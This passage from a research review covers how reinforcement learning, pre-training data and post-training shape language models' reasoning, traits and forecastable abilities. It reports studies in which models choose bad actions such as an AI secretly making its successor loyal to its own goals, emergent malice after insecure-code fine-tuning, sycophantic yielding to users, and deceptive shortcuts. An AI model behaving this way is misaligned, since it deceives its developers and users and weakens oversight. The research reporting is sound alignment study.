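The researchers repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it on single simplification steps. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits when single steps fitted within the length limit, but very few when they did not, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four harder levels, using 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although its training had never required that shortcut.

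This is the strongest evidence here that rewards alone can produce a procedure that the starting model practically never used. But the problems are difficult because of the length limit, and with more room the base model might have solved them one step at a time. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine known steps into a more efficient method, which is a narrower result than teaching a model to reason about something it could not handle before.

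### Both results in one model

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found both amplification and expansion in the same model, depending on how difficult the problems were. They generated arithmetic word problems in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. They varied the difficulty by changing the number of operations, and they could set the same calculation in a zoo, a school or a film festival. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

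Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solved nearly all | None, although pass@1 rose |
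| 11–14 operations | Solved some | Rose with training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solved almost none | Rose with training on 11–14 operations |

The gains reached 42 per cent. Training on problems with 17–20 operations worked badly because the model rarely earned a reward. Training on problems with 7–10 operations also stalled, because the model could already solve them. The useful range lay between these two, at what Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts.

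When the researchers varied the share of harder problems in pre-training, reinforcement learning helped most at a share of 20 per cent, raising pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by over 22 points. With a larger share, the final models were better, but the base models were already stronger and reinforcement learning added less.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could transfer its reasoning to another setting. The pre-training data included zoo problems of every length, but any school problems had only two operations. In reinforcement learning, half of the problems were about zoos and half about schools, with up to 20 operations. The models failed to transfer their reasoning when school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, but at 1 per cent they succeeded even on the longest school problems.

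The 1 per cent threshold applies only to this design. In another trial, school problems made up just 0.1 per cent of pre-training but covered the full range of lengths, and the models transferred their skill even without any school problems in reinforcement learning. When the 1 per cent consisted only of two-operation problems, the models needed school problems in reinforcement learning too. Transfer was minimal when school problems made up 0 to 1 per cent of the reinforcement learning stage, but a share of about 10 per cent raised pass@128 by more than 76 points. The content of the examples therefore mattered as well as their number. Even 0.1 per cent of a 10-billion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, so the models still saw many examples.

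The researchers also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning problem takes about as much computing as 20,000 tokens of mid-training, because the model writes six long answers and then processes them again to learn from them. On problems with 15–20 operations, a mixture of the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent. On problems with 11–14 operations, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. When the total computing was equivalent to at least 8.4 billion tokens, however, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. The benefit of mid-training may therefore depend on how much computing the developer has.

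### Measuring whole solutions and their parts

Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning starts. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, which pass@*k* estimates. It is similar to coverage in Chen and colleagues' theory. "Atomic primitive coverage" is how well the model carries out each necessary skill when a prompt sets up the step and names the operation. Qu scores it by the model's weakest skill, because one missing step can spoil the whole solution.

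Together, these measurements suggest what a model needs:

- **Amplification.** The model has the skills and sometimes produces a whole solution. Reinforcement learning can make its successes more frequent, with most of the gain at low *k*.
- **Limited by composition.** The model has the skills but hardly ever combines them. Reinforcement learning can help if it finds an occasional success, and otherwise the model needs examples or hints first.
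- **Limited by acquisition.** The model lacks one or more of the skills. It probably needs mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or distillation before rewards are of much use.

If a model produces whole solutions but fails the tests of individual skills, Qu advises checking the tests. The model may be using another method, or it may have memorised the answers.

Qu tested this on three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. One skill, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit number to the end. The other, G, adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both skills. Each model received different supervised training, followed by the same reinforcement learning.

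The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6% | 2.0 → 24.2% | 9.3 → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 50.0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2% | 63.3 → 99.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
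| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100% | 98.7 → 99.8% | 53.3 → 97.1% |

All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but two never combined the skills, even after reinforcement learning. A hundred combined examples were enough for those two models to start combining them.

Gemma improved from a test score of zero, but Qu found that before training it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Training could reinforce those rare successes, so Gemma is only an apparent exception. A model can therefore score zero on a test set and still succeed just often enough for training to work.

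The models in the second row of the table are a problem for the framework. They scored almost zero on G by itself, which should put them in the group that lacks a skill, yet they used G correctly within some complete solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring skills separately gives better predictions than full-solution support alone. Listing the separate skills would also be harder for a real task, such as repairing a large program, than for a task built from two known operations.

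A similar approach seems to help with competition mathematics. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the limit of its range. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, trained it with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain depended on the teacher's solutions, so it does not show that rewards alone can extend a model's range. It suggests that a few dozen examples can help a model produce correct answers for the rewards to reinforce.

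### Reasoning habits and early checkpoints

Some of what a model needs for reinforcement learning is not specific to any problem. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identified four useful habits: checking a result, backtracking from a mistake, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. According to Qu, models that lacked these habits at the start improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Further pre-training on text rich in these habits enabled a model that had stopped improving to keep learning.

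If a model sometimes checks its work, and checked answers are right more often, the rewards will make checking more common, but they can't reinforce checking in a model that never does it. This may help explain why some model families respond to reinforcement learning much better than others. Zhang and colleagues cite *OctoThinker* (2025), in which Llama models came close to Qwen's results after extra mid-training on structured reasoning. This explanation also fits Allen-Zhu's finding that error correction is hard to add after pre-training.

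A base model may have to reach a certain state before rewards can help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal et al., 2026) examines how early this happens by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training. Qu reports that reasoning improved substantially even at fairly early checkpoints, and that applying reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint could raise both pass@1 and pass@*k* at high *k*. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of solutions.

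Supervised fine-tuning cannot fully explain narrowing, because Yue and colleagues saw it in mathematics models that had skipped that stage. However, their base models had finished pre-training and could already solve many of the test problems. Bansal's early checkpoints probably had more left to learn, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' results. To test this, researchers could measure how many problems each of a series of checkpoints can solve, then run the same reinforcement learning on all of them.

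### How much disagreement remains

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies test models with different existing skills. If a base model already solves most of a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, pass@*k* has little room to rise, and reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt. If the model can perform the individual steps and occasionally combines them, rewards can build on those successes until the model solves problems it almost never solved before. If it lacks a necessary skill, rewards alone usually fail. Zhang and colleagues produced all three outcomes with models of the same size and design.

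They explain Yue and colleagues' findings by arguing that the mathematics and programming tests covered material that the base models already knew well from pre-training. This is plausible but harder to confirm, because nobody outside the companies can check it without the training data. Even if it is right, it does not explain why pass@256 fell instead of staying level. Loss of variety probably contributed to the decline, although matching the base model's randomness did not fully reverse it.

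The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues count a reusable shortcut as new even though it is made of known steps. Someone who counts only knowledge or operations from outside the model's earlier training could call the same result amplification. Either way, the practical difference for developers is large, because a model that succeeds once in 11,000 attempts is useless for a task that it might do reliably after reinforcement learning.

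All of these experiments used far less reinforcement learning than developers use for frontier models, the most capable commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million weights. Yue and colleagues tested larger models, but left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake their base models at high *k*. They suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts over several turns and sees the results, might make this possible.

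Longer runs may expand a model's abilities further, because each skill that becomes reliable can bring slightly harder problems within reach, and the developer can then train on those. An agent that runs code or searches for documents also receives information that its weights did not contain. In Zhang and colleagues' largest trials, putting the whole budget into reinforcement learning produced the widest reach on the hardest problems. But the model's answers can also become less varied over a longer run, and repeating a problem that it never solves still provides no reward to learn from.

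The small experiments are therefore better evidence of how reinforcement learning works than of how much it adds. Under the GRPO formula, a model of any size gets no training signal when every attempt fails, but the 1 per cent threshold and the 10.8 per cent gain come from one set of artificial problems. The maker of a frontier model could measure how much reinforcement learning adds by comparing the model with its earlier checkpoints at high *k*, on recent problems whose solutions are hard to guess. Outside developers seldom have access to those checkpoints.

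## Behavioural traits that carry over from pre-training

Developers also need to know how a model tends to act, such as whether it will drop a correct answer when a user objects, but they can learn little about this from tests of ability. The pre-training corpus contains text by honest, dishonest, stubborn and obliging people, so it isn't obvious which of them a finished assistant will resemble.

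### Many speakers and one assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers. They call these speakers "personas", which include real people, fictional characters and the AI systems described in the corpus. For example, to continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Post-training refines the Assistant persona, which gives the replies that users see.

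In the strictest version of this account, every fine-tuning example is evidence about what sort of speaker the Assistant is, much as the examples in a prompt are evidence about the kind of document in Xie and colleagues' theory. To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 10 per cent probability that it is a malicious one. The conscientious programmer would write a security flaw in 1 per cent of answers, and the malicious one in 20 per cent. One flawed answer in the training data raises the probability of malice to 69 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent.

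This would explain a surprising result from 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. This wider change did not occur when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. A well-meaning programmer might write insecure code on request, so these examples are no longer evidence of malice.

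A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Adding the vector makes the model's output show more of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early pre-training checkpoints could still strengthen the same traits after post-training. The paper concludes that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", but the experiment shows only that a direction for the trait survives. A model needs some such direction to predict text about flatterers, whether or not its own replies flatter anyone.

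Marks and colleagues report a test result that is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of their account. They wrote a message in which a user says they will ask for help with a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. The next word is still part of the user's message, so a model that only predicts text should give both results about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

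Post-training had therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may affect other text, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. They also cite studies that found that a small share of internal features exist only in post-trained models.

The account is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model imitating the Assistant imperfectly. They are unsure how complete the account is, and they expect longer post-training to allow more behaviour that did not come from any speaker in the corpus.

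### Changing what the corpus teaches about conduct

If a model's behaviour depends on the speakers in its corpus, changing the corpus should change the behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), training models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, conditional training, a program scored every sentence in the corpus, for instance for offensiveness, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers then started its output with the "good" marker.

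Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers only late in training. When the aim was to avoid printing personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for only the second half and 0.0023 with markers for only the last tenth. Even a tenth is far more training than developers usually do when fine-tuning. The models with markers throughout did about as well as ordinary models on language tests but worse at programming.

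These results are mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny even for 2023, and the same program labelled the training text and scored the output. The traits were properties of wording, which are much easier to score than a decision to deceive someone.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects a model's decisions. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and about 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Their baseline started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for the biology experiment. For a second model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The added text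 made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often each base model, told that it was an AI, chose the bad action:

| Training text about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
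|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents for every question based on an article, so a model might do well on these questions by recalling what it had read. They generated none for the textbook questions, and the good examples helped there too. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar subjects, so success on the textbook questions shows only that what the model learned carried over to similar questions.

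Two of the figures for the article questions are also close to the 50 per cent that random choice would produce, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that bad examples gave the model a harmful tendency. The effect was much clearer when the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training, where the rate was 74 per cent.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models in the table the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, based on the Olmo 3 recipe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline. Post-training reduced the difference between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

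After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout chose the bad action 27 per cent of the time when given only instructions on how to answer, compared with 35 per cent for the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only in mid-training, the rate was 45 per cent. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that descriptions of badly behaved AI lead to a worse assistant. The mid-training result supports that claim, but the result for the model trained on bad examples throughout contradicts it.

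Adding good examples late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. In one comparison after post-training, the rate was 15.2 per cent for the model that received them in the last 1 per cent of base training and 13.2 per cent for the model that received them from the start. A developer could therefore use this method on an existing base model with little extra training.

The models lost some general ability, with the average score on seven benchmarks falling from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. The model that had good examples throughout lost 11 points each on tests of school science and physical common sense. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they don't know how much of this was chance. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by users. Training aimed directly at deception or power-seeking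 might leave a smaller difference between the models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pre-training with a method that adds material about the desired persona from the start. At the end of pre-training, the two base models scored 49.3 and 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared after fine-tuning designed to connect the persona with the assistant's replies. A test of a base model can therefore miss a trait that later training will bring out. The base models that Tice and colleagues tested had learned from documents close to the test questions, which may be why the effect was visible before post-training.

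### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Most developers cannot repeat pre-training, but they can fine-tune existing base models on each other's data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this approach in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for this, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to between −1 and 1.

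Itzhak and colleagues chose two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, because their fine-tuned versions showed some biases in opposite directions. For example, on the certainty effect, an excessive preference for a sure outcome, fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and fine-tuned T5 scored 0.17. They then fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

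Models that get their biases from the same source should have similar scores, so the researchers tested whether scores were more alike among models with the same base or among models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. When they grouped the models by base, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them. When they grouped them by instruction data, it was 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them. They also grouped the models automatically, using scores for individual scenarios and no information about the models' origins, and the resulting groups separated the models by base with two exceptions.

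The base model mattered more than the data, although the groups overlapped considerably. On a measure of separation from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by data scored 0.03.

The biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. For example, the OLMo base model scored 0 on the certainty effect, and T5 scored 0.09. Pre-training apparently gave each model a tendency that fine-tuning on either kind of instruction data brought out. The word "planted" in the paper's title describes this better than saying the base models already behaved in a biased way.

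The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment cannot show that the pre-training text caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut one of the instruction sets from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could have weakened the effect of fine-tuning. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned on OLMo's instruction data or on a different set, ShareGPT.

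### When flattery appears

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user without new evidence. Researchers usually attribute it to preference training, in which people may reward answers that agree with them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, October 2026) tested 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pre-training, to find out when sycophancy develops.

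Each test begins with a short account of something a person did. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The main score is

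yielding = *p*(verdict changes after the opposing opinion) − *p*(verdict changes after the neutral remark)

averaged over both first verdicts. If a model changes its verdict 20 per cent of the time after the neutral remark and 70 per cent after the opinion, it scores 0.50. Subtracting the neutral result matters because weak models often change their answers for no apparent reason. At the end of its first pre-training stage, the smaller Olmo 3 did so 46 per cent of the time.

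The score rose at different stages in different models:

- In Olmo 3 7B, it went from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps at the start of mid-training, when the developers introduced instruction data.
- In Apertus 8B, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning.
- In K2-Horizon, an open model with 3.7 billion weights, the behaviour was present at the first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.

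In most of the models, preference training therefore did not create the behaviour. Later training either strengthened or weakened it. For Olmo 3, the score fell in the chat version and rose in the reasoning version, each by about 0.15 or less. Across 29 models, the median change between the base and final versions was 0.11.

### Which questions trigger it

Two models with the same average can give way on different questions. To see when this pattern forms, Huang and Cai recorded how strongly each checkpoint responded to pressure on each of 240 accounts. They then tried to predict the released model's pattern from that of an earlier checkpoint. Some accounts produce unstable verdicts even without pressure, so the researchers measured only what the earlier pattern added to that information:

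improvement = 1 − (error with the earlier pattern / error without it)

If adding the earlier pattern reduces the squared prediction error from 100 to 15, the improvement is 0.85. The researchers calculated the errors on accounts they had not used to fit the prediction.

In the three models above, no pre-training checkpoint scored above 0.15, even when the model was already giving way often. Post-training checkpoints were far more predictive. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B scored 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after preference training, while the chat version scored 0.53 and 0.92. Pre-training can thus make a model generally inclined to give way without determining which questions will make it do so.

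Models built on the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's own instruction-tuned model both come from Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut case, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent in response to an opposing opinion. For Meta's model, the chance rose only from 49 to 60 per cent.

Huang and Cai also tested whether one model's results could help an auditor find another's weaknesses. They identified the 20 per cent of accounts on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. An equally long list based on results from its preference-training checkpoint contained 90 per cent of these accounts. A list from another model with the same base contained 50 per cent, and a random list would contain 20 per cent on average.

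This result did not hold for models that skipped supervised fine-tuning. For five versions of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the base model's pattern gave improvements of 0.33 to 0.94. Reinforcement learning alone may therefore preserve more of what the model acquired in pre-training.

### Why the answer differs by model

The results on biases and flattery seem to conflict, since biases followed the base model while which questions triggered flattery depended on post-training. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared. Itzhak and colleagues used base models that differed in almost every respect, so differences between the bases could have a large effect on the results. Huang and Cai compared different post-training of the same base, so the base could not explain why the finished models differed. They also found that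 much of the final flattery pattern often formed in preference training, which the main bias experiment did not include.

The measure also excludes anything that an earlier checkpoint's verdicts without pressure already predict. Within each model, those verdicts explained a median of 71 per cent of the variation in how moral verdicts responded to one wording of the opposing opinion. Some of this may come from the base model, in which case the measure omits a contribution from pre-training. A better comparison would put two base models through the same two complete post-training recipes and measure both traits in all four resulting models.

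Developers also introduce similar material at different stages. In Olmo 3, yielding rose when developers added instruction data in mid-training. But Apertus had some instruction-style text in pre-training and still scored low until fine-tuning, so the presence of such data alone doesn't explain yielding. Huang and Cai only observed existing models, in which several things changed at once.

The experiments by Tice and colleagues give firmer evidence that timing matters. With the same kind of bad examples, the final model did better or worse than the baseline depending on whether the examples appeared throughout base training or only in mid-training. Predicting a model's behaviour would therefore require knowing both what it was trained on and in what order.

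### What short tests miss

Questionnaires can give a misleading picture of a model's character. Tice and colleagues gave their base models 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on human personality tests. A model trained without ordinary text about AI, but with added stories of AI behaving badly, had the lowest, and therefore best, scores for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. A model trained without most text about AI, and with no stories added, scored worse than the baseline, probably because it was choosing answers nearly at random. On broader traits such as extraversion, the models hardly differed.

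The two-choice questions have a related weakness. They measure which of two given options a model predicts an AI would choose. In real use, nobody lists the options, and an agent working through a long task might have to notice for itself that a shortcut would deceive someone, then carry out the deception over many steps. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests of this kind, and that their results concern inclinations rather than the ability to act on them.

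The flattery score is also an indirect measure of how models behave in ordinary conversation. It is calculated from the probabilities of two verdict words, which matched the model's written replies less well at some base and intermediate checkpoints. It also counts every change of verdict under pressure, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous study, still under review, that tested whether models abandon their own correct answers when challenged. This behaviour was largely absent from the base models that the study could measure, but it was present after post-training. Whether flattery begins in pre-training may therefore depend on whether the model is defending its own answer or one that a researcher wrote for it.

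A good result may also be lost when a developer fine-tunes the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of the good examples survived further training on harmless material. But Tice and colleagues found that the examples gave no protection against the wider misbehaviour that narrow training on unsafe data can cause, as in the experiment with insecure code.

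## What can be known about a model's abilities before building on it

A company that trains a foundation model pays for most of the computing before it learns what the model can do. A downstream developer can test the finished model but usually knows much less about how the company made it. The company's forecasts start from the pre-training loss, which is far easier to predict than the score on any particular task.

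### Predicting the loss from small models

Researchers train a series of small models, record their losses and fit a formula called a scaling law. The usual form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimate the other symbols from their small models. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If α is 0.3, ten times as many weights will halve the second term.

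Even forecasts based on scaling laws can be wrong. The two most influential studies of these laws gave contradictory advice. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of training data, while "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) recommended increasing both at the same rate. Developers who followed the first paper trained their models on too little text.

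Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that small-scale forecasts often fail because researchers tune their models too little. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights, trying different combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues still advise against relying on long extrapolations, because small errors compound.

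### Sudden gains and harsh metrics

Task scores can behave very differently from the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that seem to appear all at once as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as saying that an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. This definition is narrower than Bommasani and colleagues' use of the word. If such abilities are common, tests of small models cannot be used to predict them.

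Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives no credit unless every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

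| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully correct | Hundred-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score on ten-token answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60, but the model still fails on almost all hundred-token answers. A plot of the hundred-token score alone would stay near zero until per-token accuracy was very high, then climb steeply.

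*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler version of the same effect. A hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's scale, but the benchmark reports only whether the score is above a pass mark. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, although nothing in the model has changed suddenly.

This helps forecasters because they can measure per-token probabilities in small models long before any answer is fully correct. It is less reassuring for a developer whose program fails if one token is wrong.

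Later tests suggest that harsh metrics explain only some of the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). With four options, a model that gives each one 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, and a model that gives 0.7 to the correct one and 0.1 to each of the others has a score of 0.12. The probability and the Brier score are continuous, but like accuracy, they began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

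Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition no longer requires the change to be sudden or surprising.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects to one of the statistics behind the "mirage" argument. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The statistic divides the total gain (85 points) by the median step (10 points). The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, on which it finds discontinuities even with a different metric.

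Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that training runs still split into successes and failures when measured with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output change abruptly at the same point in training.

### How often a forecast works

Whatever causes the jumps, a model's maker needs to know how many tasks are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in which the task score was supposed to follow a simple curve:

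score = *a* × exp(*c* × validation loss) + *b*

Scores followed the curve closely on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so the researchers had not picked them for unusual results.

Comparing models trained on different corpora at the same loss also requires a common validation text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus did better at a given loss than models trained on the C4 corpus when the validation text came from C4. The C4 models did better when the validation text was a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

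Two studies can find differently shaped curves for the same task. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices. In a third comparison, scores on BoolQ seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 39 per cent therefore depends on how the original researchers set up their tests, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better methods may raise it.

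One such method uses a model's losses on individual tokens, since the average loss may leave out useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a small network takes these losses, along with the model's earlier task scores, and predicts its later scores. Another approach forecasts the loss on the correct answers to a task, then converts it to accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this is smoother but needs a fixed set of possible answers, which open-ended tasks don't have.

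Forecasts of a model's abilities improve when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser. Liu, Xie and colleagues found exceptions in controlled experiments close to the lowest possible loss. If the finding holds more generally, developers can compare two designs trained on the same data by their loss alone. They still have to train a model to learn what it can do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

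### OpenAI's published losses

The fullest public account of this problem from inside a leading company is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and agree on limits.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
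|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 0.47 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

The third column is a geometric average that follows from the second if OpenAI used natural logarithms. Small differences per token multiply over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a difference of 0.15 nats per token, the model makes the real text about 3.3 million times more probable over 100 tokens.

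OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, the important results began when the company moved to the model with a loss of 0.76. He stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be. The company can therefore plan for a lower loss without knowing which abilities will come with it.

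He wants limits because of that uncertainty. He proposes that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring them, but he doesn't say what the first limit should be.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers train on different data and use different test sets, so it is hard to compare their figures.
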